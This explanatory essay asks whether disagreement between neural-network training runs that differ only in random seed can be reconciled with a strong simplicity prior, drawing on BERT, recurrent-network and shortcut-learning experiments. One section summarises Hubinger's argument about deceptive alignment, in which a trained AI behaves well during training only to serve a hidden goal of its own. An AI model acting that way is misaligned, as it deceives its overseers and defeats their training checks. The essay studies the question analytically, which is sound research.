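# Whether divergence between training runs is compatible with a strong simplicity prior

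## Seeds, rules and simplicity priors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), feeds the network small batches of examples and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the error. Chance enters this process at several points. Engineers who train the same network twice on the same data usually get nearly the same score on held-out examples, but sometimes the two networks treat unfamiliar inputs quite differently. This seems to conflict with a popular explanation of why neural networks do well on examples outside their training data, which is that training favours simple solutions over complicated ones. If training strongly favours the simplest solution, repeated training on the same data should arrive at the same solution each time.

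### What a seed fixes

A computer makes its "random" numbers by a deterministic procedure that starts from a single number, the seed. In training, those numbers typically determine the initial weights and the order of the examples. They often also determine which part of the network dropout, a training technique, switches off at each step. A run is one complete training of a network from one seed. Two runs that differ only in seed have the same architecture, training data, measure of error, step size and length of training.

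How much the seed controls depends on the code. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on models that take both images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so every run in a group trained on the examples in the same order. The speech-recognition runs in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) all start from the same trained weights, so the seed affects only data order and dropout. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee an exact repeat, because graphics processors may add numbers in a varying order and so round them differently.

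A seed sets several sources of chance, and the outcome depends on how they combine. *The FID Lottery* (2026) varied these sources one at a time in an image generator whose training adds fresh noise at every step. Varying only the noise reproduced about 77 percent of the usual spread between seeds, and varying only the initial weights reproduced about 67 percent. The same initial weights could rank among the best three with one draw of data order and noise and among the worst three with another. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used separate seeds for initial weights and data order and found that the two had a similar influence on how small networks treated unfamiliar inputs.

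### Two rules, one training set

Suppose every training image of class A shows a red circle and every image of class B shows a blue square. A network can classify all of them correctly by colour or by shape. These are different rules, meaning different mappings from inputs to outputs, but they give the same outputs on the training images. A training set is ambiguous when two or more rules fit it equally well, and adding more red circles would leave this one ambiguous. Separating the rules takes an image like a red square, which sorting by colour puts in A and sorting by shape puts in B.

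An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, here more red circles and blue squares. Both rules score perfectly on it. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source. The useful tests for this topic contain red squares.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a real version of this example. In their training images of simple figures, colour, shape, size and orientation all varied together, so any one of them predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on mismatched combinations. All three architectures they tried relied on colour far more than on the other cues, and the result varied little across ten random initializations. Ambiguous data allow runs to diverge, but in this textbook case the runs agreed, which Scimeca and colleagues explain by the simplicity of colour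 as a cue.

In some language tasks, the competing rules are closer in simplicity. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained networks to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which English follows, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same answer on every training sentence. They give different answers on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't" to the front. A network's score on a test of such sentences shows which rule it follows, because the hierarchical rule scores 100 percent and the linear rule scores zero.

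Li and colleagues trained networks to label strings of parentheses true or false. Every true training string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every false one failed both conditions. A string such as "())(" separates the conditions, since it has equal numbers but is badly nested. On such strings, some of the smallest networks answered according to the first symbol alone, although they labeled ordinary test strings almost perfectly. That rule would have mislabeled half of the false training strings, so a list of only the rules that fit the training data would have omitted it. This is a good reason to identify a network's rule by what the network does on inputs where the candidate rules disagree.

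The general name for this condition is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented it across many practical applications, where choices as arbitrary as the seed determined behaviour that matters in use. Here, seed-to-seed divergence has a narrower meaning, covering only runs that differ in nothing but seed, perform alike in distribution and follow different rules out of distribution. A spread in test scores does not by itself establish such divergence. Across six seeds in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the share of words transcribed wrongly varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from the familiar source, but by 8.57 points on speech from another. A network can transcribe unfamiliar recordings badly without following a different rule, so only a test designed to distinguish between named rules can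 show whether the runs diverged in this sense.

### Weights, mechanism, behaviour

Two training runs can produce models that differ in their weights, in the internal steps they use to compute an answer, and in the answers they give to new inputs.

Different weights don't necessarily mean different behaviour. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Scimeca and colleagues therefore treat each rule as the set of all weight settings that produce it. The sets for colour and shape cannot overlap, because no network can label the red square both ways.

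Networks that follow roughly the same rule can use rather different mechanisms. Among the parenthesis networks that leaned towards the nesting rule, Li and colleagues found two kinds of attention head (a component that controls which parts of the input the network draws on) that tracked where the nesting broke down. Both kinds were associated with the nesting rule. But when the researchers forced all attention to spread evenly, networks with one kind of head followed the rule less well, while networks with the other kind followed it better. About a third of the networks that leaned towards nesting had no detectable head of either kind.

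The dispute over simplicity is mainly about behaviour on new inputs. A prior over rules assigns probability to mappings from inputs to outputs, and it groups together all the weight settings that produce the same mapping. Different weights in two runs are therefore not evidence against a simplicity prior over rules. Different mechanisms are a problem only for someone who wants to measure the simplicity of the mechanism itself.

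Behaviours can also be distinguished too finely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, count two networks as computing different functions if they disagree on a single test input. They trained a small network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs to a yes-or-no function, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data, and training from a thousand random initializations produced many different ones. This is unsurprising and is not divergence in the sense used here, because a rule covers all functions that nearly agree on the inputs that separate it from rival rules. For example, two networks that sort red squares by colour but disagree about one blurry square follow the same rule.

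### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The simplicity view borrows its vocabulary from Bayesian statistics. A prior is a probability for each rule, fixed before the data are seen. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the prior, on the standard view, as an expression of inductive assumptions, which serve well in some circumstances and badly in others. The likelihood is the probability of the data on the supposition that a given rule is correct. The posterior is the probability of the rule once the data are in. For a rule f and a training set S,

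P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S),

where the left side is the posterior, P(S | f) the likelihood and P(f) the prior. The denominator P(S) makes the posteriors add up to one.

Mingard and colleagues use a likelihood of 1 if a rule gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. The data therefore eliminate the rules that fail, and the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of the rest. If the prior gives the colour rule a probability of 0.03 and the shape rule 0.01, and no other rule fits, then P(S) is 0.04 and the posteriors are 0.75 and 0.25. The colour rule is three times as probable as the shape rule both before and after training, however many red circles the training set holds.

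For a neural network, the prior can be defined as the probability that the network computes f when its weights are drawn at random, before any training. Mingard and colleagues use this definition, and they estimated the prior for their small network from a hundred million random draws. A training process is a Bayesian sampler if it produces each rule with a frequency close to the rule's posterior probability. Whether training does this is an empirical question. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two probabilities over a range of architectures and datasets and found a close correlation, with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. The argument from divergence relies heavily on this correlation, because it connects claims about priors to claims about runs.

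### Description length

A simplicity prior gives simpler rules more probability. Simplicity is usually measured by description length, which is the number of bits needed to write a rule down in some fixed language.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) scores a rule by adding the bits needed to describe it to the bits needed to record the training labels given the rule. Its motivating example is a classifier for land birds and water birds. "Water in the background" is a short rule with some exceptions, while a rule about the bird's anatomy is longer and more accurate. Every exception adds bits, so with enough photographs the longer rule has the lower total. On an ambiguous training set, where the rival rules fit equally well, recording the labels takes the same number of bits under each rule, so the shorter rule has the lower total no matter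 how much data of the same kind is added.

Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the most general version of description length. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object and then halts. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced it independently in the 1960s. *Algorithmic information theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of ten thousand 1s, which has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most of that program's length is the roughly 13 bits needed to write the number 10,000. A string of ten thousand coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the string itself. A rule's complexity is that of the list of its outputs for every possible input, taken in a fixed order.

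No program can compute K for every object, so experimenters substitute something they can calculate. Mingard and colleagues used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which is related to the methods behind zip files. K also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it could reverse the order of two short rules whose values of K differ by only a few bits, which is one reason the choice of measure is disputed.

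### What "strong" adds

"Simpler rules are more probable" is a weak claim until someone says by how much. A convenient form is

P(f) ∝ 2^(−β K(f)),

where β is the sharpness of the prior. With β equal to 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the probability, and a rule ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable. With β equal to 0.01 the same ten bits cost the longer rule only about 7 percent of its probability. Both are simplicity priors. The gentle one predicts almost nothing about which of the two rules a particular run will follow, while the sharp one comes close to naming the winner.

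Whether a prior is sharp enough to favor simple functions overall also depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. When Mingard and colleagues drew their network's initial weights from a much wider range than usual, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the network mostly produced complicated ones, both before and after training. With more ordinary initial weights, the prior fell off at close to β = 1, just fast enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions, and the network learned simple targets far better. A prior can therefore favor individual simple functions by an enormous factor and still be too weak to explain why networks generalize.

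This is why defenders of the simplicity view need the strong version. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the basic strategy behind such explanations: many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and a bias towards simplicity selects one of them. An ambiguous training set creates this situation with rival rules that are known in advance, and a test shows which rule the model learned. If runs that differ only in their seed learn different rules, can training still have a strong simplicity prior?

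## Why a sharp simplicity prior predicts agreement between runs

The argument that divergence is incompatible with a strong simplicity prior is that every run has the same data and the same ranking of rules by simplicity. If runs still learn different rules, something other than simplicity must determine which rule each run learns.

### Hubinger's two cases

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a version of this argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He considered whether training might produce an AI system that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal of its own. In training, such a system would look the same as one that behaves well for the intended reasons, so the training data cannot determine which of the two would emerge. That depends on the inductive biases of training, which favour some solutions over others that fit the data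 equally well. Hubinger thought researchers understood these biases poorly, so he worked through two cases.

When path dependence is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early in training. Someone who knew the data and the right measure of simplicity could predict the result without following the training. When path dependence is high, runs can end in very different models, and predicting the result requires working out what the network learns first, what each later step requires, and how much each step improves performance. Hubinger assumes in both cases that all runs end up behaving alike on the training data. The cases differ in whether the runs also behave alike on other data.

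As evidence for high path dependence, he cited repeated training runs of the language model BERT on the same data, some of which differed greatly on unfamiliar examples. He also cited reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error and the same setup can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. That evidence is weaker here because the puzzle concerns runs that learn the training task equally well, and a failed run has not learned it.

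Hubinger cited grokking as evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a network trained on an arithmetic task does badly on new examples for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. A questioner pointed out that this did not happen without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Hubinger agreed, and suggested that weight decay might enforce the network's built-in preference for simplicity, or that without it the training signal might be too weak to move the network any further. On either explanation, an exact algorithm for arithmetic is far shorter than a large table of memorized answers, so even a fairly gentle simplicity prior would favour it. Grokking therefore gives little indication of what happens when two short rules compete.

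Hubinger's other evidence for low path dependence was the correlation Mingard found between the results of training and the Bayesian posterior. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he considered both cases plausible and thought the truth might lie between them. He also stressed that much depends on the size of the complexity gap. If the undesirable kind of system were favoured by only 10 bits, a modest change to training might reverse the preference, whereas a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He did not know which figure was closer to the truth.

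### Convergence between different models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared representation of the world. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. Two networks have similar representations if they treat the same inputs as similar to each other. Among 78 vision models, Huh and colleagues found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more alike. Better language models also had representations closer to those of vision models.

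"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence between models' representations. The first is that fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, and the second is that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution. The third, the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis, is that deep networks favour simple fits to the data and that "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". Larger models should therefore converge on a smaller set of solutions. If this is right, and if it extends to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, the random seed should make less difference to that behaviour as networks grow.

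Even the early evidence for agreement between networks was modest. Huh and colleagues measured how often an input has the same nearest neighbours in two networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score between language and vision models rose with performance but reached only 0.16, and they left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that network size alone can raise similarity scores. Wide networks use more numbers per input, which makes even unrelated representations look somewhat alike on many measures when the sample of inputs is limited. Deep networks have more layers to compare, so the best-matching pair of layers scores higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between networks and counted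 only the similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Networks still agreed substantially on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise argue that the evidence for the hypothesis supports a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

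Similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and found that models with similar representations still disagreed in their reasoning. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They also expect little agreement on inputs far outside the training distribution. Those are often the inputs on which rival rules give different answers.

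When networks converge, simplicity is only one possible explanation, as *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) notes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) raises the possibility that networks' internal structure mainly reflects that of their data. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that the easiest features may dominate every network's representations whether or not the network's computations depend on them. Two networks could then have similar representations while following different rules. The work on representations therefore cannot settle whether runs should agree on a rule, so the argument that they should depends on its derivation alone.

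### From a prior to a predicted split

Suppose that rules A and B both fit an ambiguous training set perfectly, and that B takes Δ more bits to describe. Under the prior P(f) ∝ 2^(−βK(f)), where β is the sharpness and K the complexity,

P(A) / P(B) = 2^(−βK(A)) / 2^(−βK(B)) = 2^(βΔ).

Both rules have the same likelihood, so the data leave this ratio unchanged. If no other rule that fits has appreciable probability, the two posteriors add up to one, and

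P(B | S) = 1 / (1 + 2^(βΔ)).

For a Bayesian sampler, this is also the share of runs that should follow the more complex rule. With β equal to 1 and independent seeds, the formula gives these results:

| Complexity gap | Share of runs following the more complex rule | Chance that two runs differ | Chance that 100 runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 33% | 44% | about 1 in 4 × 10^17 |
| 3 bits | 11% | 20% | about 1 in 130,000 |
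| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.2% | 91% |

The prediction changes quickly with the gap in complexity between the rules. At 10 bits, a researcher would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the more complex rule even once. At 3 bits, 26 runs would be enough. Predicting agreement therefore requires a large gap as well as a sharp prior, because a prior that halves a rule's probability with every extra bit can still produce frequent disagreement when the rules are within a few bits of each other.

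### Working back from the runs

The same formula can turn an observed split into an estimate of the prior's preference:

βΔ = log₂(share following A / share following B).

If 100 runs split 50–50 between two rules, the true share of either rule probably lies between 40 and 60 percent, allowing for sampling error. The odds are at most 1.5 to 1, which puts βΔ within about 0.6 bits of zero. A 90–10 split would give an estimate of about 3.2 bits.

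A split among 100 runs can show that two rules are nearly equally likely, but unanimous runs cannot distinguish a clear preference from an overwhelming one. If all 100 runs follow rule A, the share for rule B is probably below 3 percent, so βΔ is probably at least 5 bits, but it could also be 50 or 5,000.

We can estimate only the product βΔ from the runs. With β equal to 1, a 50–50 split means that the rules differ by less than about 0.6 bits. With β equal to 0.01, the same split is compatible with a gap of nearly 60 bits. The split could therefore come from a sharp prior and rules of nearly equal simplicity, or from a weak prior and rules that differ substantially. More runs of the same experiment would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate β from Δ.

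Separating β from the complexity gap requires an independent measure of complexity. A researcher could train the same kind of network on several ambiguous training sets whose rival rules differ in complexity by known numbers of bits. If the prior has the assumed form, plotting the log odds against the gap would give a straight line with slope β, whereas a single ambiguous task would give only one point.

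### The premises

The argument from "training has a sharp simplicity prior" to "runs should agree" depends on four premises, and each of the four replies denies one.

- **Training samples the posterior.** The reply from optimizer noise denies this for close cases, where accidents of training may decide the outcome.
- **The complexity gap is large.** The simpler rule must be ahead by enough bits for the prior to make it dominant. The reply from near-ties denies this and can leave the prior as sharp as before.
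- **The measure of complexity is the right one.** The rule that a researcher counts as simpler must also be the one that the network's prior favours. Those who think simplicity has been measured in the wrong terms deny this.
- **Every run has the same simplicity prior.** According to the reply from pretrained weights, the weights left by earlier training act as the real prior. Networks that were pretrained separately may then have different priors. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights share a prior, but it need not rank rules by their simplicity.

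If training runs disagree, the prior is not sharp or at least one of these premises is false, but the disagreement alone does not show which. The first premise has been tested most directly.

### How closely SGD follows the posterior

In Mingard's main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to label handwritten digits as odd or even. The researchers trained it a million times from fresh random weights and stopped each run as soon as the network labelled all 10,000 training images correctly. After each run, they recorded its answers on the same 100 test images. These answers defined the function the network had learned, out of 2^100 (about 10^30) possibilities.

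They separately estimated the posterior, which is how often each function would appear if one chose weights at random and kept only those that fit the training data. They did this without gradient descent, by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of how an extremely wide network with random weights behaves.

The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. For the common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten, while the average function had a probability of about 10^−30. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7 percent of the training runs. Correlations were similar for images of clothing, film reviews and several variants of SGD.

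Mingard explains the agreement by the enormous differences in how many weight settings produce each function. If one function occupies a vastly larger region of weight space than another, training is likely to reach it from many more starting points. This heuristic argument does not require SGD to be an exact sampler. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which the noise in SGD would lead it to sample the posterior. The noise would have to be equally strong in all directions, stay constant throughout training and have the right overall strength. Real SGD noise is uneven, and Mingard's runs stopped too early for us to assume they had reached a long-run equilibrium.

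The agreement also weakened when the prior favoured particular functions less strongly. After the researchers randomized 20 percent of the training labels, the functions found by both methods covered 99.3 percent of the posterior but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. Training still found nearly all the functions that the posterior favoured, but it also found many that were improbable under the posterior. Training settings also had an effect. In one set of runs, raising the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent, although the prior had not changed.

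The most important limit for the argument from divergence is the precision of the match. A factor of ten, about 3.3 bits, is negligible when probabilities range over 30 orders of magnitude, but it is enough to overturn a 3-bit preference between two rules. A training process could pass Mingard's test and still split 50–50 where the posterior predicts 89–11. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment did not check whether training follows the posterior when rival rules agree on images from that source but disagree on others. The experiment supports the first premise for large gaps in probability but leaves it uncertain for small ones.

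### Why a rule's weight is a sum

The split formula treats each rule as a single object with a single complexity. In practice, a rule covers many functions, and each of these versions has its own description length. The prior probability of a rule R is therefore a sum:

P(R) = Σ P(f), over all functions f that count as following R.

How much the longer versions contribute depends on how fast their number grows. Since there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, the total prior probability at that level is proportional to

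2^K × 2^(−βK) = 2^((1−β)K).

With β equal to 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability. This was roughly true of the small network of Mingard and colleagues before training, when it had ordinary initial weights. With a slightly gentler prior, where β is 0.9, a level's total probability grows about a thousandfold for every 100 bits of added complexity.

Training data change this balance, because most complicated functions get some of the training labels wrong. Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training by multiplying the prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. Their prediction matched the main pattern across a thousand training runs for each target function. But when the training set is ambiguous between two rules, any variant of either rule that gets every training label right remains possible, however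 it treats other inputs. The number of such variants can then affect which rule training produces.

Suppose the colour rule has one version of 100 bits and the shape rule has eight versions of 103 bits. With β equal to 1, the colour version is eight times as probable as any one shape version. The eight shape versions together are as probable as the colour version, so a Bayesian sampler would choose each rule half the time. A researcher who compared only the shortest descriptions would predict an 89–11 split in favour of colour.

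Hubinger first compares classes of models by counting the models in each, and then by comparing only the simplest member of each, which he says usually approximates a simplicity prior well. This shortcut works if the number of variants grows more slowly than the penalty for length, because the longer versions then add little weight. When β is close to 1, as it was in the network of Mingard and colleagues, the longer versions can add as much weight as the shortest one. The Δ that matters for the split is then the difference in bits between the total weights of the two rules, and the gap between their shortest descriptions may be a poor estimate of it.

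### Path dependence and simplicity preference

Hubinger's low path dependence case combines two claims, that training runs reach the same solution and that this solution is the simplest one. One can be true without the other, because a preference for simple rules concerns which rules are common across many runs, while path dependence concerns what decides the outcome of an individual run.

Mingard defines the probability that SGD finds a function as, roughly, the share of starting points that lead to it. These probabilities can match the posterior even if each run's outcome depends heavily on where it starts. Suppose the posterior gives two rules 50 percent each, and half of all initial weights lead to each rule. Training then samples perfectly from the posterior, yet the seed determines which rule a run learns. Mingard's result is therefore weaker evidence for low path dependence than Hubinger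 took it to be, because it implies agreement between runs only where the posterior is concentrated on one rule.

All four combinations of path dependence and simplicity preference are possible. The colour networks of Scimeca and colleagues showed low path dependence and an apparent preference for simplicity, since different initial weights led to the same simple cue. Training could also have low path dependence without a preference for simplicity if it always selected the rule needing the least computation, a preference Hubinger calls a speed prior. Every run would agree, but the fastest rule might need a long description. A large lookup table, for instance, can be quick to use but very long to write down.

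High path dependence can also occur with a preference for simplicity. In the parenthesis experiments of Li and colleagues, the competing rules were all short, yet the initial weights and the order of the examples affected which rule a small network came to resemble. High path dependence can occur with only a weak preference for simplicity too. When Mingard and colleagues started networks from unusually large random weights, the networks learned many different functions, typically more complicated than the one they were supposed to learn.

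An experiment can also show path dependence without testing the simplicity view. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had the same seed and went through two training stages in opposite orders, followed by a shared final stage. After 10,000 updates in the final stage, average accuracy was 98.6 percent for one order and 98.5 percent for the other, but the networks in a pair still disagreed on 2.7 percent of examples, on average, and had measurably different internal representations. The order of training had a lasting effect, but the comparison did not rank the networks by simplicity. A test of the simplicity view needs such a ranking, fixed before the runs begin, and a count of how often the runs agree.

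## What repeated training runs show

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

The best-known experiment on repeated runs used BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of general text and released in 2018. BERT is very small by current standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained it further for one particular task, which is called fine-tuning. They did this 100 times, starting each time from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

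The 100 networks were trained to label pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training pairs came from MNLI, a large collection. On 9,815 new pairs from the same source, all the networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1 percent of these pairs, and all 100 mislabeled the same 526.

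McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes three shortcuts. The most important here is the lexical overlap heuristic, which treats a sentence as implying any other sentence built from its words, so "The doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The other two are narrower. The subsequence heuristic treats a sentence as implying any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic treats a sentence as implying any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

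HANS includes pairs for which each shortcut happens to give the right answer, and on these every run did well. The runs came apart on pairs for which lexical overlap gives the wrong answer:

| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence (not implied) | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
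| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

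Most of HANS produced no such spread. In the three main categories where a shortcut gives the right answer, no run scored below 93 percent. Scores ranged from 1 to 14 percent where the subsequence heuristic gives the wrong answer, and from 3 to 24 percent where the constituent heuristic does. The agreement was most striking on passives, where all 100 networks got nearly every example wrong. Almost all of them labeled "The student was stopped by the doctor" as implying "The student stopped the doctor," even though their scores varied widely on sentences like "The doctor visited the lawyer."

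On swapped sentences, the runs differed in how consistently they followed a shortcut, rather than dividing cleanly between two rules. A run that scored zero always applied the shortcut, and the best run, at 66 percent, still gave the shortcut's answer about a third of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent on HANS, so no run had firmly learned to tell subjects from objects. The formula from the previous section needs a count of runs for each rule, so it does not apply directly.

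MNLI is also not perfectly ambiguous. It wasn't designed to fit two rules equally well, and some of its sentence pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. In one pair, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the second sentence swaps the horses' names. All 100 networks got it wrong. Such pairs give the correct rule some advantage in likelihood, though evidently not enough for the networks to learn it.

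### The convergence argument in reverse

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that many local minima, meaning weight settings that no small change would improve, are "equally attractive" to a network with weak inductive biases. The initial weights and the order of examples then determine which minimum a run reaches. They suggest that models with stronger biases would vary less between runs, and that training sets covering more kinds of sentence might also reduce the variation.

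McCoy and colleagues infer from disagreement between runs that the preference is weak, which is the previous section's argument in reverse. Their inference depends on the same premises as that argument. If one of them fails, the runs could disagree even though the network has a strong bias in general. The idea of many minima also suggests that the runs ended in separate basins, but test scores alone cannot establish that.

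The passives are a problem for this explanation, because a learner with only weak biases should vary on them too, unless something in MNLI or in BERT's pretraining determines how to treat them. The 100 runs seem instead to have been strongly biased on some kinds of sentence and weakly biased on others. Any account of the experiment, whether or not it appeals to simplicity, has to explain both.

The runs shared their pretrained weights, so the experiment varied only a small part of what it could have. McCoy and colleagues guessed that also repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a result in line with that guess. Across 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds, with ten fine-tuning runs each, the pretraining seed accounted for more of the variation in generalization than the fine-tuning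 seed did.

### Earlier experiments with recurrent networks

Three studies from 2018 had already found large differences between seeds. All three trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, on artificial tasks, with certain kinds of example deliberately left out of the training sets. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models, have since largely replaced recurrent networks.

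Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 networks to replace each symbol in a string with symbols from a matching set. The training strings had five to ten symbols and no repeats. Every network scored above 99.7 percent on new strings of this kind. Scores ranged from 0.15 to 97.6 percent on strings of 11 to 15 symbols, and from 45.7 to 99.85 percent on strings with repeated symbols. The network that did best on long strings did worst on repeated symbols, and the two scores had a correlation of −0.71 across the 50 runs. The networks seem to have learned to rely on different accidental regularities in the training strings, some on length and others on the absence of repeats.

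McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, gave networks the question-formation task described earlier, in which the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb and the hierarchical rule moves the main one. They trained six architectures on two versions of a small artificial English, with 100 initializations for each combination. Whether the runs agreed depended on the architecture. The GRU, a type of recurrent network, moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. Most runs of another recurrent network, the LSTM with attention (a mechanism for looking back at earlier words), also followed the linear rule, but one followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. When attention was added to the GRU, it usually moved the main auxiliary, even though the training data were the same. If simplicity explains both GRU results, then which rule is simpler must depend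 on the network.

The largest of these studies is also the hardest to reconcile with a preference for short descriptions. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 networks on eight lookup tables, each mapping every three-bit string to another, and on the 64 ways of applying two tables in succession. They held back two of the eight possible inputs for each combination. A network that had learned to apply one table after the other would get these right without having seen them. Most networks learned the training examples, but only about 2 percent scored above 80 percent on the held-back inputs, and the average score was 19.6 percent.

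By a rough count, chaining appears to be by far the shorter rule. There are 40,320 possible tables, so specifying one takes about 15 bits, and specifying eight takes about 120. Storing the training examples of all 64 combinations separately would take about 900 bits more. The successful networks seem to have learned each combination's code as a name, without reading the two table codes inside it. Recording which tables each name stands for would take about 6 bits per combination, or 384 bits in total, so chaining would still be around 500 bits shorter. With a sharpness of 1, practically every run should have found chaining. A defender of the simplicity view has to argue either that training often fails to reach the simplest rule, or that chaining tables is not simple for a recurrent network, even though it is a short program.

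Liška and colleagues also retrained 1,000 networks from the initial weights of one of their best runs and another 1,000 from those of one of their worst. Both groups were about equally likely to succeed. Success apparently depended on chance differences during training, in the order of the tasks and weight updates.

### When every seed takes the same shortcut

Other experiments have produced almost complete agreement between runs. The clearest examples come from image recognition and simple numerical data. In one of them, unlike in the BERT experiment, the researchers ranked the rival rules by simplicity in advance.

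In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number separated the two classes with a single cut. Each of the other 49 also predicted the class perfectly, but required four cuts because its values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes. To find out which numbers the trained networks relied on, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of them across examples. Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference to their predictions.

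When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the complex ones reached 100 percent accuracy, so the networks were capable of using them. Yet networks still relied on a single simple feature when the data also contained 249 complex ones. Shah and colleagues also tested images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero above a car in one class and a one above a truck in the other. Four standard image-recognition architectures all used the digit and ignored the photograph. Shah and colleagues then averaged the predictions of independently trained networks. If even a few runs had relied on a complex feature, the average should have responded to that feature, but in their artificial datasets it did not.

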